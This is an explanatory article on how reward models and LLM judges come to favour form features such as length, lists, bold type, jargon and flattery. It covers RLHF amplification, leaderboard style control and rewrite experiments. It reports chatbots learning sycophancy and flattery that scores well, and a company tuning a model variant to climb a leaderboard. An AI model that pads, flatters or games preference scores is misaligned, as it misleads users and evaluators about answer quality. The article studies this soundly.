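# Which rhetorical structures reward models learn to prefer, and why that matters

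## How a taste for certain wording gets into a reward model

A reward model is a language model trained to give each answer a single score that tracks how much human raters would like it. Once a chatbot's underlying model can write fluently, companies use these scores to make its answers useful and safe. The approach took hold because almost anyone can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

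A reward model's scores depend on presentation as well as content. Length, bulleted lists, bold type, a confident tone or a phrase of the form "not X but Y" may change an answer's score even when its claims stay the same. Training against a reward model makes a chatbot produce more of whatever scores well, so if certain wording raises scores, the chatbot will use it more often. Readers may then find its answers more convincing even if they are no more accurate.

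### From a rater's choice to a score

First, a rater sees two answers to a question side by side and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later systems. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that the company used a screening test to hire 40 contractors and collected their rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers usually discard the strength of each preference, so "much better" and "slightly better" both become one winner and one loser.

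The pairs partly record the developers' taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI meant InstructGPT's raters to extend the researchers' preferences. The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a chat room, and screened applicants for agreement with their own rankings. But no set of instructions settles every choice between a paragraph and a list, and the rater's own habits can decide the rest. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

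Raters do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs a second time after three days and chose the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when the first verdict had been "much better" and 59% when it had been "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. Two answers that differ only in wording will presumably tend to get a "slightly better" verdict. A preference for certain wording is therefore hard to see in any one choice, but it can still show up clearly across tens of thousands of them.

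Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only the better of those on offer. An answer is still chosen when both are wrong.

To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r and that the chance of a win depends only on the gap between two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

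If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves these chances unchanged.

Developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it scores an answer to a question with a single number. They then train the model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, the penalty is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the score, σ is the logistic function and the winner is the answer the rater chose. The penalty is 0.13 when the winner scores two points higher than the loser and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

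This penalty doesn't depend on the rater's reasons. Suppose that, between answers of otherwise equal merit, raters pick the one with a numbered list five times for every four times they pick the one without. The reward model fits those pairs best if it adds ln(5/4), or about 0.223, to the score of an answer for having a list. The best fit is the same whether the list helped the rater follow the answer or just made the answer look like it took effort. More data will not necessarily distinguish these cases. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and a feature that only accompanies quality can be indistinguishable from one that contributes to it.

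### From the score to the chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model, called the policy. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Without it, the policy can be optimized too heavily for the score, which only approximates what people want, and end up producing text that scores well but helps nobody.

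A simpler use of the score is best-of-n sampling. The system draws n answers from a model, scores them all and returns the top one. The model doesn't change, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, so any bias in the pairs toward certain wording reaches the policy directly. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The mathematics is still close to that of RLHF, since DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. However, DPO only widens the gap between the two answers. Lambert describes how the probability of both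 often falls, which leaves it unclear what kinds of text become more likely instead.

LLM judges are general language models that developers prompt to pick the better of two answers or to grade one. A judge may not have been trained on raters' choices for the task, in which case its preferences come from its earlier training and its instructions. The instructions for MT-Bench, a widely used test, tell the judge not to let length influence it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that models that write out their judgments handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary reward models and also show a rationale. Lambert, however, finds that LLM judges tend to do worse than ordinary reward models on tests of agreement with known preferences. Judges are cheap, though, and many developers now use them instead of human raters to choose the winning and losing answers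 for DPO, so a judge's preferences can enter another model's training data.

"Preference model" is a convenient term for reward models and LLM judges together.

### When liking a form is a mistake

A form feature is any aspect of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same. Examples include length, lists and bold type. Hedges, which express uncertainty ("I'm not entirely sure, but"), and contrast constructions, which reject one alternative to assert another ("not X but Y", "X rather than Y"), are also form features. The line between form and claims is not perfectly sharp, because a hedge can be part of the claim if the writer really is unsure.

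Rewarding a particular format is often reasonable. A cook can find step four of a numbered recipe faster than the fourth sentence of a paragraph, so a reward model that scores the numbered recipe higher has learned something true about what helps people. Scoring a condolence letter higher because it uses a numbered list would be a mistake, but a reward model could easily make it if most of the lists in its training data appeared in answers to practical questions.

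A preference model has a form bias if it still prefers a form feature when content is held fixed and careful readers do not share that preference. A preference that disappears when content is held fixed is not form bias, because the feature was only correlated with better content. Nor is a preference that careful readers share, since that is what the model is meant to learn.

The second half is harder to apply than it looks, because readers differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why, using two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of answers. In one example, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Among the disagreements that the researchers sorted by cause, verbosity played a part in 38% in one dataset and 44% in the other, and format in 20%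 and 32%. Hallucinations and other errors accounted for 14% and 24%, so most of these disagreements came from different preferences and not from mistakes.

A Bradley–Terry model has no good way to record a split in raters' tastes. It could in principle give the two answers nearly equal scores, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored such answers about as far apart as answers on which the raters agreed. This held even when the training data included every rater's vote and not only the majority's.

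In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the majority of three human judgments as a workable substitute for "careful readers" in their measurements. They built pairs of versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature of form. In one of their examples, one version lists three benefits of exercise in a sentence and the other gives much the same benefits as numbered points. From these pairs they computed the skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which a preference model favors the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate, which is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority.

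An ideal model would have a miscalibration rate of zero and the same skew rate as people, which need not be 50%. But a model can match the human skew rate and still have a high miscalibration rate. If people favor the list in 60 of 100 pairs and a model also favors it in 60, their skew rates are equal, but the model could still disagree with people on as many as 80 of the pairs.

The majority vote of three people may differ from a careful reader's judgment. If the three are hurried and prefer padded answers, a reward model that scores padding highly will look well calibrated when compared with their votes.

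### Why a slight preference grows in training

Odds of 1.25 to 1 mean that raters choose the answer with the feature 55.6% of the time, all else equal. RLHF can turn this small preference into something much larger because it trains the policy to maximize its average reward minus β times its distance from the reference model. Researchers measure this distance as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. A small β means a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

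This problem has an exact solution. One can rewrite the objective as the KL divergence between the policy and a particular target distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the target itself:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If a form feature adds δ to the reward of any answer that has it, the odds that the policy uses the feature rise by a factor of exp(δ/β). Since δ is the logarithm of the raters' odds ratio, this factor is the odds ratio raised to the power 1/β. With the raters' odds ratio of 1.25, the policy's odds rise by a factor of 1.25 at β = 1 and by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, at β = 0.1.

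If the starting model uses the feature in 10% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 9. At β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 9.3 to become 9.3 to 9, so about 51% of answers use the feature. At β = 0.05, the odds are multiplied by 87, and the share rises to about 91%. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger preference.

| How often raters choose the answer with the feature | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
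|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 11% | 27% | 55% |
| 55.6% (odds ratio 1.25) | 12% | 51% | 91% |
| 60% | 14% | 87% | 99.7% |

A reward model can learn a taste for certain wording from a slight lean in a minority of judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a case in which a fifth of all judgments lean toward one kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that kind of answer moves from 50% to 53%, which produces a reward gap of 0.12. The paper is about the effect of stress on raters, which it proposes as a hypothesis to test, but the arithmetic is the same for any shared lean. Hiring more raters of the same kind does not reduce the lean, because more data averages out random errors but not errors in a consistent direction.

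The effect compounds when developers train in rounds, as some do, making the latest policy the new reference model each time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, at the ideal optimum, k rounds with the same reward give the same result as a single round with β divided by k. Two rounds at β = 0.1 would take the feature from 10% of answers to 51% and then to 91%.

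Raters' mild and legitimate preference for a feature can produce monotonous prose even when the reward model makes no error. In this example, the reward model has learned the raters' odds exactly, but the policy ends up using the feature in nine answers out of ten, although 44% of the raters' choices went against the feature.

The calculation rests on assumptions, and real training will break some of them. One is that the feature is independent of everything else in the reward. If answers with lists also tend to have better content, their share will rise further than the formula gives. If their content is worse, the share may rise less or even fall. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version, using a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user as their case. A trait becomes more common when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among answers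 with the trait than among answers without it. When β is large, this amounts to comparing mean rewards, but when β is small, the few highest-scoring answers dominate the averages and can reverse the direction that the mean rewards would suggest. The result also depends on the starting model, because a trait that it never shows, or always shows, cannot become more common.

Another assumption is that the reward model learns exactly the raters' odds ratio. It may learn a smaller or larger effect, and it may apply that effect to questions where raters never showed it. The scale of the scores matters too, since multiplying every reward by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by that constant. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. An outsider can therefore learn little from a value of β without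 knowing the scale of the rewards.

The formula also describes the end point of perfect optimization, which a run of fixed length is not guaranteed to reach. Lamparth and colleagues ran one of their experiments for 600 steps at β = 0.02, where the example above would give a share of more than 99.9%. The example is best read as showing how much a small preference could grow.

Best-of-n amplifies the preference differently, by choosing the highest-scoring of n drafts. If the drafts are otherwise equal, the system returns one with the feature whenever at least one draft has it. If 10% of drafts have the feature and n = 16, that happens 81% of the time. Real drafts differ in many ways that change the score by more than 0.223, so the effect will usually be smaller. Shapira and colleagues also derive the general condition for best-of-n, and in their experiments a larger n increased agreement with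 users on questions where the reward already favored it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether preference models have form biases and whether those biases matter.

Records of raters' choices are plentiful, and they come from the process that produces reward models. Their main weakness is confounding. Long answers tend to contain more information, so a correlation between length and winning does not show whether raters liked the length or the information. There is also some doubt about what the records measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters' answers are not settled preferences, and that the inconsistency is systematic rather than random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure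 applies to judgments of harm, not wording, but it does undercut the idea that noise in such records averages out.

Experiments with edited pairs try to avoid confounding by changing only the wording of an answer, so they can show that a feature causes a higher score. But a rewrite that adds jargon may also drop a fact or change the tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. The edits also tend to be heavier than anything a chatbot would write unprompted.

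Studies of human readers test how people respond to wording when the researchers know which claims are true. These studies do not involve preference models, but they are needed to tell whether a model's preference is a bias or accurately reflects what people want. However, participants usually read short texts on subjects chosen for them, with little at stake, so they may not respond as a paid rater or an ordinary user would.

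The only direct way to test whether a reward model's preference ends up in a chatbot's prose is to train a policy against that reward model and compare the policy's writing before and after. Each run is expensive, so most studies cover few models and settings. Training also changes many properties of the text at once. If bold type becomes more common after RLHF, the reward model may have been rewarding bold type itself or something that usually appears with it.

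## What raters chose: patterns in preference records and public leaderboards

Preference datasets include both the winning and losing answers, so researchers can count which features of form are more common in the winning answers. Public leaderboards, where visitors vote for one of two chatbots' answers, add hundreds of thousands more choices.

### Formats in winning and losing answers

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared the length and style of winning and losing answers in four datasets. One holds 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous chatbots a question and pick the better answer. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning answers and 15.8% of losing ones. Bold type, lists and an affirmative tone were also more common in winning answers.

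The gap for exclamation marks looks small partly because in many pairs both answers have them or neither does. A reward model can learn about a feature only from pairs that differ in it. The two percentages imply that when only one answer had exclamation marks, it won at least 54% of the time. The share is 54% if no pair had them in both answers, and higher if some did.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4, as a judge, typically has the same preferences as people but more strongly, and that it also favors emojis and links, which people do not. In AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judges, winning answers were 36% longer than losing ones, compared with 20% in the human votes. But the two datasets are not really comparable, because AlpacaEval always compares another model's answer with one written by GPT-4. If GPT-4's answers usually win, any feature common in its writing will appear to be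 preferred. Also, the gap in exclamation marks between winners and losers was smaller in AlpacaEval (1.5 percentage points) than in the human votes (2.8).

The way developers ask for a judgment may also affect which answers win. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 graded each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the answer with the higher average won. Winning answers were only 13% longer than losing ones, and exclamation marks were slightly more common in the losing answers. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that the separate grades drew attention away from format, although the answers also differed from those in other datasets.

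Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. They counted only pairs in which one answer had a given feature and the other did not. The structured answer, usually a list, was chosen 65.5% of the time, while the answer with jargon was chosen 54.4% of the time. If the list itself accounted for the whole gap for structured answers, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would go from using lists in 10% of its answers to using them in more than 98%. That assumption is doubtful, since people may write lists when they have more to say. Skywork also reflects more than raters' taste, because it pools several datasets, including OffsetBias, which researchers built to counteract biases in reward models.

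Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested whether preference models respond to the format itself by removing a format from answers that contained it and having seven preference models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each format. The table gives the skew rates in percent, counting a tie as half a win.

| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
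| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

With 200 pairs, chance alone can move a rate about seven points above or below 50%. Six of the seven models clearly favored bold type, but their rates for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. FsfairX, at 15%, preferred the version without emojis in about 85% of pairs. That is as lopsided as most of the results that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues call biases, but they list emojis among the formats on which FsfairX shows no bias. The models seem to have learned different formatting preferences from different training data.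 The developers of OffsetBias-RM made it by training FsfairX further to remove several biases, but the skew rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

The skew rates show that format changes the verdict, but no human judged these pairs, so we can't tell which of these preferences careful readers would share.

### How a leaderboard separates style from strength

Chatbot Arena began as a project of the research group LMSYS and later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. It ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives a strength to each chatbot instead of a score to each answer. A chatbot that writes long, attractively formatted answers might therefore rank above a more capable one that writes briefly.

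LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. It adds four features of the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here s_A and s_B are the chatbots' strengths. The z terms measure how the answers differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages, and the γ terms are the weights the regression estimates. For each z, LMSYS computes the ratio (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B) and then normalizes it, where f is either the count or the length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token difference count for more between short answers. The ratio is 0.33 in size for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

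The regression can estimate all the strengths and weights together because the same chatbots are compared many times and the difference in length between their answers varies from question to question. If A beats B more often when its answer is unusually long compared with B's, the weight on length goes up. A's wins raise its estimated strength if it wins just as often whatever the lengths.

LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with length alone, and with only the three for Markdown, the markup chatbots use for formatting.

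| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalized unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, then between equally strong chatbots, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time. An answer with one unit more bold type wins 50.5% of the time. The weight on lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to contain lists and the regression then attributes much of length's effect to lists.

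Controlling for style reordered the middle of the table much more than the top:

| Chatbot | Rank without control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

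Without the controls, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, small versions of larger models, tied for sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With both controls, GPT-4o mini fell to 11th and Grok-2 mini to 18th, while Claude rose to fourth.

Later records agree more about length than about formatting. LMArena (2025) found its style weights "fairly stable" in votes from April to July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate leaderboard, where people compare answers partway through their own conversations. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3, which often returned text without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone.

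Bold type seems to matter more in French votes than in LMSYS's data. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Bold type and a varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning, whereas bold had the smallest weight in LMSYS's regression. The two studies measured different sets of features, and in the French data too, many of the associations with formatting, length and language overlapped. A feature's rank therefore depends a good deal on which other features are in the regression.

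Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which also uses the method for its own ratings. *RSI Arena*'s two sets of votes gave length weights of 0.169 (95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.370) and 0.394, compared with LMSYS's 0.249. *DSArena* (2026) applies a similar regression to reports written by data-analysis agents.

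Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search ranking went back to having no style control by default in August 2025, because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms for votes collected by turning some ordinary chats into battles. One corrects for an advantage to the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

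### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta released a different version to the public. Meta's materials called the leaderboard version an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard battles.

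LMArena published more than 2,000 of those battles, along with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected companies to, and that Meta should have been more open about entering "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". LMArena then ranked the public version, which placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

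LMSYS's original style control measured neither emojis nor tone, so it would have missed part of the problem. Arena has since tested a version that includes both, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental Maverick's emojis and tone therefore probably raised its rank. The gap between the two Mavericks is a poor measure of this effect, since customizing a model can change the content of its answers as well as their style.

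Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that gives Arena's users early access to a model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Companies may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena gives them the scores privately and shares conversation data to help them improve their models. A company that tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score is in effect doing best-of-n sampling, with whole models in place of drafts and voters in place of a reward model. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct for luck in the first round, but a style that pleased the first voters will probably please later ones too.

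### What a style weight mixes together

Length is still confounded with content after style control. LMSYS gave the example of a chatbot that explains its steps on a reasoning question, which makes its answer longer and perhaps also better.

Suppose that votes depend on length with a true weight γ, and also on q, the amount by which A's content is better than B's on this particular question, with weight λ. Suppose too that q tends to rise by ρ for each unit of extra length. A regression that leaves out q will then report a weight on length of roughly

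γ + λρ.

The reported 0.249 could come from voters who like length for its own sake (ρ = 0), or from voters who do not care about length but value what the longer answers contain (γ = 0). If longer answers tend to be worse on a given question, ρ is negative and voters like length more than the reported figure suggests.

The adjusted ranking has the same ambiguity. If thorough explanations are better, style control takes away some of the credit a thorough chatbot has earned. The adjusted strength also still includes the effect of anything outside the formula that voters respond to, such as charm. *What Wins a Vote?* notes that LMSYS could not determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

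The confounding that comes from chatbots' strength is easier to remove. Stronger chatbots may write longer answers, in which case length will predict winners even if nobody cares about it. Liu (2026) predicted the winners of LMArena's 2025 votes from 11 features of style, without including the chatbots' identities in the regression. Word count was the best predictor, but its weight fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when Liu compared only chatbots whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the apparent appeal of length had come from mismatches between strong and weak chatbots. LMSYS's regression avoids most of this problem by estimating the chatbots' strengths alongside the weights on style.

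In these close battles, Liu's style features together still ranked a random win above a random loss 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when chatbots are evenly matched is too strong, because the prediction is only modestly better than chance. Two chatbots that are equal on average can also give answers of very different quality to the same question, and the better answer is often better formatted.

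An apparent preference for a style can also reflect what users asked for. In Arena's analysis of tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them, which makes an insulting answer the right one. An average over all questions doesn't separate these requests from the rest, so it would be a mistake to train a chatbot to be ruder because of it.

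Scale AI found that users of its leaderboard preferred answers that took longer to load, even after it controlled for length and Markdown. It suggests that people may unconsciously take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but allows that an unmeasured cause may be responsible. Users are unlikely to want slower answers for their own sake, so loading time may have a positive weight because it accompanies something else they like. Lists could have a positive weight for the same reason.

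A single weight also averages over people who want different things. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found stable differences in how much participants' ratings rewarded length. People who had written that they wanted shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight. Participants' stated priorities among general qualities did not predict that weight. With a median of six conversations per participant, information about the individual improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

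LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its analysis was observational and said that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown.

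## Experiments that change only the form: length, lists, bold type, jargon and vagueness

Leaderboard votes cover only the answers that chatbots happened to write. With a preference model, a researcher can take one answer, make a second version with more of some feature of form, such as bold type, and compare the two scores. Writing thousands of second versions by hand would take too long, so researchers use a language model, which tends to tidy up other things in the answer too.

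### Why researchers rewrite an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* how much this tidying can distort a result. They looked at whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They then added typos to 30% of the words in only the reviews that start with a vowel.

One of the misspelled reviews scored −7.6. The researchers asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o change the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has the typos, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the opening vowel, which is zero.

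The same procedure works for a feature such as lists:

1. Take an answer that contains a list and ask a language model to remove the list and change nothing else.
2. Ask the model to put a list back into the result.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the list from the score of the version with it.
4. For answers that had no list to begin with, add one first and then remove it.
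5. Average the differences over many answers.

This is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

To see why the errors cancel, suppose a score is the sum of two parts, a + b. Part a depends on the feature and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. Part b depends on things the rewriter may change without being asked, such as spelling. Comparing an original answer with a rewrite mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of these unrequested changes, because b may differ between the two. If the rewriter makes the same sorts of unrequested changes in both directions, b has the same average in both rewrites and drops out of the average difference between their scores.

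The argument works only if the score is a simple sum and the rewriter makes the same sorts of changes in both directions. The first assumption would fail if, for example, a reward model penalized typos only in answers with lists. The second is more doubtful for the features that matter here. A rewriter may add a short introductory line whenever it turns a paragraph into a list, and delete that line whenever it turns the list back into a paragraph. Because that change always accompanies the list, a second rewrite won't cancel it.

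In the typo experiment, the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero, as it should, while the estimate from a single rewrite fell further below zero as the researchers misspelled more of the words. Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers gave. They suggest that the "length bias" of these models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. They also found that OffsetBias-RM, which was trained to remove biases including length, had improved less on length than it had seemed, and that the training may have taught it to penalize complexity.

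The measured effect of a feature can also depend on whether the experiment adds or removes it. Removing lists from answers measures how much they help where a writer thought a list was suitable, while adding lists to answers that lacked them measures how much they help elsewhere, and the two results can differ substantially. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed bold type and lists from existing answers, so they measured the appeal of formatting where chatbots already use it.

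### Where models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare preference models with people on five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote the answers and both rewrites. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. Vagueness is only partly a matter of form, since a vague answer makes weaker claims than a specific one.

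Each feature had 100 pairs, with three human judgments per pair. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The reward models favored the version with more structure in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1% (the skew rate). Across the five features, they went against the human majority in an average of 39.4% of pairs (the miscalibration rate). The presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so on average the models preferred responses with these features, while people slightly preferred responses without them.

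The features behind these averages differ widely. Structure had the lowest miscalibration rate, at about 15%, because people liked the structured versions about as much as the models did. By the definition used here, that preference is mostly not a form bias. But if the models and the people had each independently picked the structured version at random 89.5% of the time, they would have disagreed on only 19% of pairs. The models had learned that people like structure, but they were not much better than chance at telling which answers it suited.

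By contrast, the reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon, favoring the version with it in 47.5% of pairs, while people favored that version in only 20.9%. The miscalibration rate was above 50%, and it would be 49% if the models' choices at these rates were unrelated to people's. The models' choices therefore gave practically no information about which jargon-filled answers people would accept. Training a chatbot against such a model would not necessarily add jargon to its answers, but it would do little to remove it.

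Length comes closest to the usual idea of a form bias, since the models leaned toward the longer version and people chose it only 33.7% of the time. Longer answers tend to win on leaderboards, and the difference is probably in what the extra words contain. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so it could add little except padding, whereas leaderboard voters may have liked the additional information in longer answers. Jargon shows a similar reversal. In the Skywork data, an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, but most people rejected jargon when the rest of the answer was roughly the same.

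The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on about 40% of the pairs.

The human verdicts are inconsistent. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, excluding ties and three-way splits. Three raters choosing at random between the two responses would average 75%. The actual raters scored 80.7% for structure but only 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, though they could also vote "tie", which lowers the score a little. With votes this inconsistent, a second panel of three would often reach a different verdict from the first. If every length pair had the same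 33.7% chance of a majority for the longer version, two panels would disagree on 45% of pairs. Some of the measured miscalibration on length must therefore come from noise in the human votes, although noise would not explain why the models leaned one way and people the other.

Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three raters for that test were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expertise. They knew the experiment's purpose and could presumably recognize a deliberately vague answer.

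### Longer answers no longer always win

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have selected their training data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, to test whether this worked. Math problems suit this test because an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct.

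For each problem, the researchers had a small Llama model write a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They then had it expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the short and long correct answers to the incorrect one equally often.

None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, based on the language model DeBERTa, picked the correct answer at chance level when the two answers had similar lengths, but picked it much more often when it was padded, so its scores evidently depended on length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and preferred the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. They included Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models at the time.

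Few readers would prefer a wrong answer to a math problem over a correct but wordy one, although it is reasonable to dislike padding, as the human raters in the previous experiment mostly did. The test has a weakness, however, because only the long answer had been rewritten. If the small Llama model sometimes muddled the reasoning while padding it, a lower score would have been justified.

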